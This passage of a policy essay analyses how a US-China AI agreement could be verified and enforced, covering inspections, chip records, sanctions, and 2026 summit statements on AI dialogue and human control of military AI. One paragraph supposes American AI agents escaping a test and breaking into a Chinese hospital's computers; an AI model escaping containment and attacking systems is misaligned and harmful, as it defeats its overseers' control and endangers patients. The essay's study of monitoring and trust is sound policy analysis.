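Chip records are a particular problem because China increasingly makes its own chips. The United States would have to trust Chinese producers' figures or send inspectors into their factories. China would need the same assurance about chips designed by American companies, and might also worry about hidden functions in them.

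AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors use monitoring systems the companies already operate. This saves time, but the inspected company controls the evidence. A state could deceive inspectors with false logs, or unknowingly pass on wrong information. AI Frontiers also suggests that inspectors could use a company's own AI agents to search its records, but the inspectors would then depend on the system they were supposed to check. Independent AI tools would be safer, but both governments would have to trust them.

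A government also has to trust that inspectors will keep their access. Russia stopped admitting American inspectors while the New START limits were still in force. Even if inspectors stay and measure everything correctly, the limit may be wrong. Baker and colleagues warn that verifying a technical rule, such as a maximum number of operations, doesn't show that the rule makes anyone safer, so the parties have to trust the experts who chose it.

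The least technical of these assumptions is that someone will respond quickly to a violation. Suppose inspectors need six weeks to find a forbidden training run, experts need four more to rule out an accident, and the two governments then argue for ten. The violator would have 20 weeks before any response, and better sensors would shorten only the first six.

### Enforcing an agreement against a powerful state

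MIRI's draft treaty proposes the most ambitious response to violations. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by restricting large training runs and research that could make those limits useless. Verification is central to the treaty because the parties don't trust each other. If a country were building a dangerous system anyway, coalition members would normally start with measures such as sanctions and travel bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its hardware by force.

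Such threats would be more believable against a small country than against China or the United States, because bombing a data centre in either of those two could start a nuclear war. Each might doubt that the other would do it, especially on ambiguous evidence. The coalition's leaders would then be the hardest members to punish. The draft's supporters can reply that a government might risk nuclear war if superintelligence could kill everyone. But a government that doubted this danger would also find the threat less believable, and might cheat.

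Governments can restrict trade as a milder penalty. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten severe trade restrictions to get China to agree to a mutual slowdown. The same threat could discourage China from cheating later. Carrying it out would also hurt American companies, and China could respond with restrictions of its own. A country that signs under pressure may be more tempted to cheat than one that signs because it fears the same danger as the other side.

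Governments could also agree on penalties in advance. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, calls for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. If both sides had already agreed how to respond to a particular warning, they would have less to argue about when it appeared. Some monitoring devices could also switch off the chips they monitor. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve a shutdown, to prevent abuse. But if the accused country is one of those parties, it can block the penalty.

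### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China are a long way from an AI agreement with monitoring. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, they agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match almost word for word except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence" for the subject. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that the next round will be in November. Neither side promised to limit anything or to admit inspectors.

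The incident channel needs little trust because neither country gains much by misusing it. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the attack could look deliberate, and a quick call might prevent retaliation. But the White House can only pass on what it knows, and a company may be slow to notice its own part in an attack, as OpenAI was with Hugging Face.

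Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks contained this agreement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions.

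In November 2024, Xi and President Biden reached a narrower but firmer understanding that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in their written accounts of the meeting. The 2026 understanding has no shared text, so it is unclear whether a person has to approve each strike or only the general plan. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side had explained how the 2026 understanding would work.

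An understanding between states that AI-enabled weapons will wait for a person's approval would be extremely difficult to verify. A drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. Harack and colleagues consider agreements on AI-enabled weapons among the hardest to verify, even after years of work. The understanding therefore rests almost entirely on trust and on each army's wish to keep control of its weapons. That wish may be strong in peacetime but weaken in a war where waiting for approval means losing.

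This partly fits Amodei's ranking of possible agreements, which runs from a ban on narrow, dangerous uses of AI, through shared testing, to a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The ranking is based on what governments might accept, not on what inspectors could verify. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons may be politically easy but very hard to check, as the Biological Weapons Convention shows. Inspectors could more easily confirm that a company had run an agreed test, though not that it had submitted its most capable model. A speed limit is hard both to agree on and to verify, because governments would be tempted to break it and experts disagree about how to measure speed.

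Amodei wants democratic governments to attempt the international step of his plan only "to the extent this is possible", and he considers verification a serious challenge. In November, he praised the incident channel but rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also wants to keep American controls on chip exports. Those controls would help preserve the American lead that makes a slowdown less risky for the United States, but they also give China a reason to suspect that the slowdown is meant to keep it behind.

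Trump's position makes a demanding agreement unlikely for now. On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, he rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AI Frontiers argues that only political will is missing, and that a shock such as mass unemployment or an AI-enabled attack could create it quickly.

### Chinese views on trust and verification

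Chinese officials have said more about the relationship they want with the United States than about inspections. On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was willing to continue its AI dialogue with the United States and wanted the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI. According to Xinhua's Japanese service (2026), he presented the talks as part of building a stable relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". In Shenzhen, Xi asked for AI cooperation and urged the United States to avoid disruptions over Taiwan. In these statements, neither Guo nor Xi mentioned inspectors or said whether trust has to come before them.

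In July 2024, China suspended talks with the United States on nuclear arms control and non-proliferation. Its foreign ministry said American arms sales to Taiwan had damaged mutual trust and the political atmosphere the talks needed. China thus treated some political trust as a condition even for discussing limits. If it took the same approach to AI, a dispute over Taiwan could end inspections that were working well.

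However, China does not object to inspectors in principle. As a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it admits that treaty's inspectors. Because they work for an international organisation under rules that apply to every member, their visits are less like an accusation than visits by American officials would be. Guo's preference for the United Nations suggests that China might accept an international AI inspectorate more readily than the exchange of national inspectors that AI Frontiers proposes.

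Chinese commentators often doubt American motives. In *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article for the state-run *Global Times*, Chen (2026) quotes experts who urge cooperation and say that even the winner of an AI race could not escape its dangers. Ten days later, Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) reported that Chinese experts thought both sides of the American debate over whether to slow AI down were trying to contain China. Chinese and Russian state media choose which experts to quote, so these articles are weak evidence of what Chinese specialists think in private. They do suggest how the Chinese press might present an American request to inspect Chinese laboratories.

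Some leading Chinese scientists think verification methods should be developed now. In a 2024 statement from Venice, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Western researchers in calling for independent research into ways for states to check safety claims made by developers and possibly by other states. The signatories wanted the research to be international so that it would be neutral. On this view, governments could start building the tools before they trust each other. The signatories do not speak for the Chinese government.

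American researchers have made similar suggestions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects each country to reduce risks mainly for its own sake, whatever the other does, but thinks talks could help each learn about the other's safety practices. The Center for American Progress did not expect a treaty from the September dialogue, but urged both governments to start discussing how to moderate the speed of AI development. The Institute for Progress wants the dialogue to produce joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and attempts to defeat the proposed technology. If each country let the other test monitoring equipment at one civilian data centre, both could learn how well it worked before their security depended on it.
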